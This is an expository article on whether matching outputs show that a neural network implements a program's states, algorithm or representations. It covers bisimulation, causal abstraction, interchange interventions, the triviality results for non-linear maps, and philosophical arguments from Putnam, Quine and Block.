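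The proof is short. Suppose that the second system has the same forecasts after histories $h_1$ and $h_2$. Write $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the original's forecasts after those histories, and $J$ for the second system's shared forecast. Then

$$d(I_1, I_2) \le d(I_1, J) + d(J, I_2) \le 2\varepsilon < \Delta.$$

No two states of the original are that close, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ must also lead to the same state in the original. In one of Cifuentes's examples, a system emits one of three symbols at each step. All three are equally likely at the start. After that, the system repeats the last symbol with probability ½ and switches to each of the others with probability ¼. The closest two forecasts differ by ½ − ⅓ = ⅙, so the result applies if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/12.

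Linear transducers are more robust. They store their state as a vector and multiply it by a fixed matrix for each input-output pair. The vector's entries don't have to be probabilities and can be negative. The smallest linear form is unique up to a change of coordinates. If this form is finite-dimensional, the smallest linear form of any sufficiently similar behaviour maps to it with an error at most proportional to the difference in outputs. Rare histories matter less here because a history's vector shrinks with its probability. The constant of proportionality depends on the behaviour and may be large. Cifuentes gives no uniform bound of this kind for linear transducers that are larger than necessary.

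Even when states match closely, outputs can differ more as sequences get longer. A coin with a 51% chance of heads is hard to distinguish from a fair one after ten tosses but easy after a million. Cifuentes bounds the total difference in outputs by giving longer sequences less weight, multiplying by a factor $\gamma$ for each extra step. An error of $\varepsilon$ per step then leads to a total difference of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For example, the bound is 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

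### What neural-network papers mean by "bisimulation"

Papers on neural networks also use "bisimulation" for relations that have little to do with memory. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) relates units within each layer of one network. Two units belong to the same group if they have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total weight from each group in the previous layer.

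In Prabhakar's example, two units in one layer always have equal values. One unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 3, and another gives them weights of 2 and 2. If the shared value is $v$, both units in the next layer receive $4v$, so those two units also have equal values. Merging each group of equal units into a single unit produces a smaller network that computes the same function. A looser version lets the constants and total weights differ by up to $\delta$, and Prabhakar bounds the resulting change in the outputs.

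Prabhakar's relation describes hidden layers, but matching outputs do not imply it, so finding it requires the weights. Suppose one network has an extra hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Removing the unit changes no output, but her method keeps it unless another unit in its layer meets the conditions for merging with it.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, define approximate bisimulation through outputs alone. Their relation is essentially the approximate equivalence of Eleftheriadis and colleagues, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The method joins the two networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs, then bounds that difference over all the inputs. A compressed network can pass with $\varepsilon = 0$ even if its hidden layers have nothing in common with the original's. When a paper reports that two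 networks are bisimilar, readers therefore need to check whether the relation pairs internal states or only outputs.

### Where the states are in a network

A proof that a relation between states exists does not show where those states are in a network's activations. The proof for deterministic machines pairs states solely by their future outputs. If a network with memory reproduces the alternating machine's outputs, some of its memory settings correspond to E and the others to O. A single number in the memory might distinguish E from O, or the distinction might depend on all the numbers together.

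Matching outputs can't establish matching internal states, because a programmer can always rearrange a network's memory without changing its outputs. For example, if a network stores 32 numbers between steps, a programmer could multiply them by an invertible matrix before storing them each time, then undo the multiplication before the network uses them again. With exact arithmetic, the original and modified networks produce the same outputs and are bisimilar, but each number stored in the modified network may be a mixture of all the original ones.

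A network might not store the distinction from one step to the next. A Transformer can process the whole history each time it produces an output, so it could recount the "continue" inputs at every step. Its state, in the sense that bisimulation requires, would then be the history so far.

Cifuentes's results have the same limit, because they concern abstract machines and apply to hidden layers only if networks contain such machines. He cites experiments that found predictive states in Transformers. He also suspects that networks favour linear transducers, because network activations are vectors, but he knows of no experiment that has found one in a network.

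In a closed loop, the Breakout network receives the board and chooses a move, and the game then produces the next board. The network keeps no memory between moves, so the loop's state is the game's current position. If we replace the network with a program that chooses the same move in every position the loop can reach, the new loop is bisimilar to the original. We can show this by pairing each position with itself. Both loops start in the same way, and the same move from the same position leads to the same next position or, if the game involves chance, to the same possible positions with the same probabilities.

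The 49,189 matching moves are evidence that the loops are bisimilar, but they do not prove it, because the relation has to cover every reachable position. The loops can also be bisimilar even if some moves differ. When the paddle is already against the left wall, moving left has the same effect as staying still. If the program stays still there and the network moves left, their moves differ but the games they play are identical.

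The bisimulation pairs positions in the game with positions in the game and does not involve the network's 64 hidden units. Six of those units may track the ball and predict where it will land, as the decompilers concluded from the weights. But a lookup table that makes no such prediction would produce the same closed loop. Connecting a program's variable for the landing column to particular units requires examining those units or changing their values.

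## Do matching outputs show that the network runs the program's algorithm?

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A program can compute it with the operation XOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Here are two ways to do it:

```
left-first:    m = a XOR b;   return m XOR c
right-first:   m = b XOR c;   return a XOR m
```

Both programs return the same answer for all eight inputs, so comparing answers can't show which of them a network runs. An interchange intervention can, if the unit of the network that holds m has been specified. With 000 as the base input and 100 as the source input, the intervention copies that unit's value from the source run into the base run. On the source input, m is 1 in the left-first program and 0 in the right-first one. After the copy, the left-first program returns 1 (from m = 1 and c = 0) and the right-first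 program returns 0 (from a = 0 and m = 0).

The two programs' predictions differ on only 32 of the 64 possible input pairs, the pairs where exactly one of a and c changes between base and source. If a network runs the left-first program and a tester mistakenly assumes that its unit computes b XOR c, the network's outputs will still match the right-first program's predictions on the other 32 pairs.

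### What causal abstraction requires

*Causal abstraction* turns this kind of test into a definition. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a common language for people who study the insides of networks, partly to stop them from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with how a network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a system runs an algorithm. The definition has four steps:

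1. Write both the program and the network as a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from earlier variables. The network's variables are its units.
2. Assign each program variable its own group of units, and give a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some units may remain unassigned.
3. Fix a group of units at chosen values in the network, and fix the matching variable at the translated value in the program.
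4. Run both. The network's state, once translated, must equal the program's state.

In symbols, the requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(P_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $i$ is the intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the program $P$, and $\tau$ translates the network's state. If this holds for all interventions on whole groups that have a translation, the program is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network keeps each variable. The separate groups in step 2 supply that.

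Geiger and colleagues give an example from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. Two identical shapes match two identical faces, and two different shapes match two different faces. The obvious program computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first pair is the same, and $B_2$, which does this for the second pair. It then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$. For inputs of 0 and 1, a simplified form of their network computes

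$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3),$$

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big), \quad \text{where } d_1 = h_1 + h_2 \text{ and } d_2 = h_3 + h_4.$$

The network answers "yes" if $y$ is 0. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal only if the first pair is the same, so together they can represent $B_1$. For the base input 0, 0, 1, 1, the right answer is "yes". On the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. Copying these values into the base run makes $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$, so $y = 0.01$ and the network answers "no". The program also answers "no" when $B_1$ changes from 1 to 0 in its base run.

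With inputs of 0 and 1, this task is equivalent to computing parity, and a program that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$ gives the same 16 answers. Using more than two kinds of object would distinguish the two programs without any intervention. For square, square, circle, triangle, the original program answers "no" because only the first pair matches. The rival program finds a difference in both comparisons, so it answers "yes". Testing a wider range of inputs can therefore provide some of the evidence that would otherwise require looking inside the network.

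Trained networks seldom pass every test, so researchers report the share they pass, the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it for one program variable and a finite set $X$ of inputs as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{b \leftarrow s} = P_{b \leftarrow s}\big].$$

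Here $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, $P_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the program's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. For three-bit parity, the sum has 64 terms. For a language model, researchers sample pairs, so the earlier limits on what a sample with no mismatches can show also apply here.

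A trained network may also spread a variable over many units that hold other information too. In one network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of units gave a constructive abstraction until a layer's activations were rotated. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation. It rotates the activations from the base and source runs, replaces a few of the base run's rotated coordinates with the source run's, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the program's predictions. Because the rotation is fitted to those predictions, the claimed match needs to be tested on new pairs of base and source inputs.

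An interchange intervention could also check the decompilers' account of the Breakout network, in which four first-layer units predict where the ball will land. The test would use two boards with the ball moving the same way and the paddle in column 5, but with the ball due to land in column 2 on one and column 8 on the other. The four units' values from the column-8 board would be copied into a run on the column-2 board. If the account is right, the paddle should move right instead of left. The paddle has to be in the same place on both boards because information about it must also pass through the only six units that connect the board to the rest of the network. Lehmann's tests, which disabled the parts that a network's author had named, are a cruder version of this test.

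### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is perhaps the best-known case of two algorithms for one task. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small networks trained on this task could learn different algorithms.

In both, the network places each number on a circle. The "clock" procedure adds the two angles, which takes a multiplication of the coordinates. The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 7 the midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven, and doubling that angle gives 3 o'clock. If $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two procedures give a candidate answer $c$ the scores

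$$\text{clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

Both are highest at the right answer. But 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every pizza score is zero. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on all of them.

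Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the procedures apart. One measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, which matters for a pizza but not for a clock. The other measured whether making the same small change to the network's representation of $a$ or of $b$ has the same effect on the output. In a pizza it does, because the output depends only on the sum of the two representations. Networks with ordinary attention behaved more like clocks, and networks with attention fixed to be uniform behaved more like pizzas.

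Neither test swaps an internal value. The first compares scores, while a response-level test might compare only answers. The clock and the pizza are therefore functionally equivalent when only their answers are compared, but not when their scores are. The second test widens the input domain by changing the representations to values that no actual number has.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argued that both kinds of network use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. On this view, each circle narrows down the answer, and the network combines the results.

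Both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with training methods. Stochastic gradient descent is an algorithm, Adam is a version of it with its own rule for updating the weights, and any working implementation of Adam also has a specific learning rate. Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on which of these differences we count, much as functional equivalence depends on what we observe.

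### Many explanations of one small network

Even at a fixed level of detail, many explanations may pass the standard tests. Méloux and colleagues showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes the XOR of two bits, $A$ and $B$, with two hidden layers of three units each.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own. They tested every possible part by deleting the rest of the network and checking the output, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by assigning each unit a gate that fitted its activations and the gates of the units feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings, or about 45,500 in all.

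They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching for groups of units that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, excluding mappings that only narrowed another one. Both formulas reached this accuracy, and a single formula could reach it at several locations in the network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates.

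These counts exaggerate the disagreement. In a different XOR network that the paper describes, four of 56 formulas had a perfect mapping. Two of them are

$$\text{not}(A \text{ and } B) \text{ and } (A \text{ or } B), \qquad \text{not}\big((A \text{ and } B) \text{ or not}(A \text{ or } B)\big).$$

These are the same formula rewritten by De Morgan's law, and the search placed their intermediate values in the same units, with 0 and 1 swapped. Few people would call them different algorithms. The circuit test is also weak, because it compares only outputs and the task has just four combinations of bits (with some noise added). But other differences go beyond notation. In the same network, the value of "$A$ or $B$" could be located in either of two units.

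*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits with different wiring can run the same algorithm in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to copy the token that comes next. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. An automatic method searched for circuits in five Pythia models, three times for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

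The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences probably come from the search method choosing among redundant connections rather than from specialisation, since even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Connections found with one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from one band also worked in runs on another.

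This negative result means little if the test cannot detect real differences, so the team checked it on small networks trained to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. Disabling components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the team's method detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, and it did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components.

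Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. In light of the Pythia results, that standard seems too strict for comparing algorithms. A better test is whether the explanations predict different outputs under some intervention, as the left-first and right-first programs do on 32 pairs. Explanations that always predict the same outputs may be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that describe different quantities but make identical predictions.

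### Does every network run every algorithm?

A perfect score can mean very little if the tester has too much freedom in choosing the mapping. Consider a network that copies the three bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ into its first layer, then adds the copies to get $s$ and outputs

$$s - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2).$$

For $s$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is the parity. The network counts the ones and never computes the XOR of two bits. But all 64 interventions match the left-first program if the tester assigns m to the copies of $a$ and $b$, and all 64 match the right-first program if the tester assigns m to the copies of $b$ and $c$ instead.

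The tester's translation rule computes the XOR. Replacing the copies of $a$ and $b$ has the same effect as giving the network another ordinary input, so the intervention adds nothing to a response-level test. One sign of the problem is that the chosen units hold more information than the variable they are supposed to represent. The copies hold 00 on some inputs and 11 on others, although $a$ XOR $b$ is 0 in both cases.

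Philosophers know this problem from Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Suppose a rock passes through four distinct physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$, in order. Let E mean "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and O mean "$r_2$ or $r_4$". The rock then goes through E, O, E, O, like the alternating machine.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that matching one actual sequence is not enough. Implementing the machine also requires that the system *would* have moved to the right state if it had been in a different state or received a different input, and nothing about the rock determines what it would do on the input "stay". Chalmers also described the machine's state as a list of components and required a separate part of the system for each. This rules out mappings that group whole physical states together.

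Causal abstraction meets both demands, because it tests what would happen under interventions and gives each variable its own group. But the problem returns if the tester may first transform the activations in any invertible way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under interventions with values that actual inputs can produce. Their theorem has four further conditions:

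- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the theorem works because each input produces different activations, so the transformation can recover the input from them and calculate any variable in the program. After a swap, it can turn the result into activations that produce whatever output the program predicts.

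The theorem guarantees that such a transformation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to serve as the transformation. One of their tasks is to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to", where the answer is Ann. The program they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

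The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also gave alignment scores of 100% for models that could not do it. Two of the language models tested, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but the team aligned the program with both. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models of every size with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex transformation gave a nearly perfect score at every stage.

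On the task with two pairs of objects, an ordinary rotation scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the two comparisons happen early. With the more flexible transformations, the difference between layers disappeared. But even these transformations scored only about 50% for a program that stores the first object and does everything else in one step, probably because they were too small.

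Geiger and colleagues accept that, given the theorem, the network implements the program in a minimal sense, because someone who had the transformation could control the network exactly as the program predicts. But they deny that every such transformation provides an explanation. A good explanation helps to predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a contrived transformation is unlikely to do that.

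### Restricting the map

The most direct answer to the triviality objection is to allow only simple maps, chosen in advance. Rotations are a popular choice. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use any variable that a weighted sum can recover. For the counting network, the tester could require a single unit to represent m. Each candidate unit would then match each program on only half the pairs, so both programs would fail.

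A strict limit can also rule out a correct explanation. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence in layers, with the size of an activation marking each symbol's position. No linear map can separate these layers. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can join causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the program's variable. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but the added flexibility made such false pathways more likely.

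A second safeguard is to test the map on new interventions, though the value of the test depends on what is new about them. Sutter and colleagues' transformations passed on test sentences outside the training set, but the score was low when those sentences contained only new names. The transformation had probably learned something about particular names, whereas a variable for word order should work for any names. Geiger and colleagues propose a similar test for the task with two pairs, in which arrows replace the faces. Someone who compares relations should still be able to do the task.

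Testing a map on new interventions won't catch every bad one. In the counting network, the map's translation rule for $a$ XOR $b$ is correct on all eight inputs, so it would pass on any held-out pairs. We can rule it out only by limiting what a map may compute.

A third safeguard is to fit the same kind of map, with the same effort, to a network with random weights. If the program aligns as well with the random network as with the trained one, the score is not evidence of what training produced. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the complex transformations would have failed this control. Linear maps did better. They came close to a perfect score only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so part of the score may have come from the maps rather than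 the model.

If a simple map works in the trained network, carries over to new kinds of input and fails in random networks, it is much harder to attribute the match to the map. This is good evidence that the network uses something like the program's intermediate variables. Another program might still pass the same tests, so the strongest case would also compare the program with its most plausible rivals, using interventions on which their predictions differ.

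### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All these methods need a candidate program, and for many tasks nobody has one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an algorithm, whatever it may be. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure for networks $F$ and $G$ estimates this from the activations:

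1. Make a variant of $F$ by changing parts that play no role in the task. The variant should still run $F$'s algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert $F$'s activations into the variant's and back. Do the same for $F$ and $G$.
3. Record a 1 if the variant is at least as close to $F$ as $G$ is, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat this many times, and then with the roles of $F$ and $G$ exchanged.

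If both networks run the same algorithm, a variant should be closer only about half the time, so the two averages should add up to about 1. If the variants are always closer, the averages add up to 2. The score is $1 - |t - 1|$, where $t$ is this total, so it is about 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They produced 100 Transformers from each program. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly differed. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting program with a duplicate-finding one scored 0.01. The procedure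 therefore distinguished individual programs as well as the two broad types.

They then compared language models on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

The theory behind the procedure gives limits in both directions. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two interpretations, measured as the furthest that any network in one set lies from its nearest counterpart in the other. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the difference between the two networks' activations that remains after the best linear conversion. Under several assumptions about how stable the activations are,

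$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far each network's activations are from a linear match with its outputs, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its activations. The term $L$ bounds how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the activations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how vague each interpretation is, as the largest distance between two networks that implement it.

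Suppose $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.1, $L$ is 1, and $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\omega$ are each 0.05. The distance between the interpretations is then at least 0.15. It is at most 1.0 if both interpretations are so detailed that $\kappa$ is 0.1, and at most 2.8 if $\kappa$ is 1. So a large difference in activations can rule out a close match between algorithms, but similar activations can establish a close match only if the interpretations leave little room for different implementations. With unrestricted maps, almost any network would implement any interpretation, so $\kappa$ would be as large as possible and the upper limit would be uninformative.

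The procedure also depends on knowing which parts of a network play no role in the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva identified these parts from published circuits. But repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour, so a part that one search leaves out may still contribute, and changing it might then alter the algorithm.

To compare a network with a program this way, a researcher would compile the program into another network and make variants of it, as Sun and Toneva did with their six RASP programs. A low score would be evidence that the original network doesn't run the program's algorithm, even if all their outputs matched. A high score would be evidence that it does, though a related program might also score well, as the four sorting programs did.

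## Do matching outputs show that the network represents what the program's variables stand for?

Even when a network runs a program's algorithm, it remains to ask what the steps are about. These two functions perform the same step:

```
def cost(price, quantity):   return price * quantity
def area(width, height):     return width * height
```

The two functions also have the same meaning in one common sense of "semantics", where a program's meaning is the mapping it computes from inputs to outputs, which computer scientists call its denotation. Some define meaning more finely, as the series of intermediate states the program passes through on each input, and the two functions agree on that too. But they differ in semantic content, since `price` stands for an amount of money and `width` for a length. Response-level tests are evidence about denotation. Whether they are also evidence about content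 depends on what gives a variable its content, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Renaming every variable

Renaming every variable in a program leaves all its outputs the same, so no test that compares outputs can support one set of names over another. The inputs don't determine the names either, even for a variable that tracks the ball, because the Breakout network receives only 600 numbers.

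A programmer could encode an ice-hockey game, seen from above, in the same arrays of numbers as Breakout. The puck would replace the ball, and a goalkeeper sliding along the bottom row to block it would replace the paddle. The puck would rebound off the side boards, and a mark on the ice would show where it was one step earlier. The Breakout network could then control the goalkeeper with no change to its weights or to the function it computes. A program with variables called `puck` and `goalkeeper` would match the network as well as one with `ball` and `paddle`. Interchange interventions would not distinguish the two programs either, because both predict the same change in output after every swap.

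W. V. O. Quine made a related argument about human language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator points at other animals, asks "Gavagai?" and notes whether the speaker agrees. "Rabbit" fits all the answers, but so does "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these the word refers to, so more evidence would not settle the question.

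Quine says that "rabbit" seems the obvious translation because the translator takes for granted that the speaker resembles us in having a short word for rabbits and none for their parts or for brief stages of their lives. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes the passage, which is from *Word and Object* (1960).

The same problem arises even if everyone agrees that the game is Breakout. On a single board, only the trail shows which way the ball is moving. A unit that switches on when the trail is to the right of the ball might represent "the ball is moving left" or only "the trail is to the right". Away from the walls, each is true whenever the other is.

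### A table that plays the same game

Quine's translator can observe only behaviour, but a researcher with the weights can also look inside the network. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that shows why looking inside matters. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and types the next sentence from it. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

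Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, but he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

Nobody could build Block's machine, since its list would be far too long, but a Breakout version is feasible. Because the network ignores the bricks, a table with at most 100,000 rows, one for each arrangement of ball, trail and paddle, could reproduce all its moves. The table never computes where the ball will land, so a variable called `landing_column` would not correspond to any step in it. Block's argument is about intelligence, but the table shows that it also applies to what a system represents. Two systems can give the same outputs even if only one has an internal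 state that the variable describes.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Even if this objection holds for conversation, it gives no way to distinguish the Breakout table from the network, since their moves are the same by construction.

### What behaviour can rule out

Outputs still rule out many possibilities for what the network represents. Suppose the ball is near the right wall and moving right, but high enough to bounce off the wall and land to the left of the paddle. A network that followed the ball's current column would move the paddle right, while one that predicted the landing column would move it left. A few boards like this can show that the network does not use the ball's current column to guide the paddle.

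Behaviour also gives no evidence that a system represents something that never affects what it does. If changing the number of bricks never changes the network's move, its outputs are no evidence that it counts them. A unit could still encode the count, but a count that never affects the moves doesn't help explain them.

So the choice of names is less free than the renaming argument implies. "Ball" and "puck" both fit the pattern of movement, but "number of bricks" does not. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues similarly that the indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree, and probably not a very high one. Output tests can narrow down a good deal what a decompiled program's variables might stand for, but they can't show that any particular unit represents one of those things.

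### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

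To test for information, a researcher trains a *probe*, a separate small model that tries to predict the property from the activations. Let $Z$ be the property, $h$ the activations and $H$ the uncertainty in bits. If $L$ is the probe's expected loss (the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities), then the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L.$$

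If the ball is equally likely to land in any of ten columns, $H(Z)$ is about 3.3 bits. A probe with an expected loss of 0.5 bits would show that the activations carry at least 2.8 bits about the landing column.

Carrying information about a property is a weak condition, because the board and the row number in the lookup table both carry all the information about where the ball will land. Harding therefore tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activations so that they carry less of it, while other properties stay readable. The output should then get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were"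 would be no evidence that the model had used that information.

A more specific test changes the value instead of removing it, as the interchange intervention on the Breakout network's four landing-column units would do.

In Harding's test for error, the tester instead corrects a suspected mistake in the activations and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The tester changes the activations so that they indicate a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the suspicion. Likewise, if a Breakout network misses a ball, the tester can read the predicted column from its units and correct it if it is wrong. If the prediction was already right, the mistake lies in a later step.

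These tests are hard to carry out fully. One set of activations can carry information about many properties, and changing the information about one property may disturb the others. Nobody can check every other property, or every way later layers might use the activations. Harding presents her definitions as an ideal that experiments can approach, and suggests comparing each change with random changes of the same size.

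Philosophers also disagree about the error condition. The case for it starts from notions of information that leave no room for mistakes. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing required carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for beliefs and instead requires accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity.

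The condition is worth keeping for decompiled programs because it lets us make predictions from a variable's name. If a variable is called `landing_column`, for example, we can predict which moves would improve if its value were corrected.

### Looking for a program's states inside a language model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a language model keeps track of what a program does while writing it. They trained the model on 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions in Karel, a language for steering a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids that showed the robot's world before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of the test cases.

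As the model wrote each instruction, the researchers recorded its activations and ran the unfinished program to find the robot's current state. They trained probes to predict from these activations the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. They call the geometric mean of the three accuracies "semantic content", although it measures only what a probe can recover. In the second half of training, this figure and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

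But even if the activations stored only the starting grids and the instructions so far, a flexible probe could learn to run the instructions and compute the robot's states itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained new probes on the same activations, but with the robot's states recalculated under different rules. One version swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", and the other gave all five instructions new meanings. A probe that had learned to run stored instructions should do equally well under all three sets of rules.

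| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Probe accuracy fell in every case, which is evidence that the activations fit the real rules better than the altered ones. Swapping left and right lowered the strongest probe's accuracy only slightly, as expected. When there are no obstacles, this swap just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could convert the original state into the new one.

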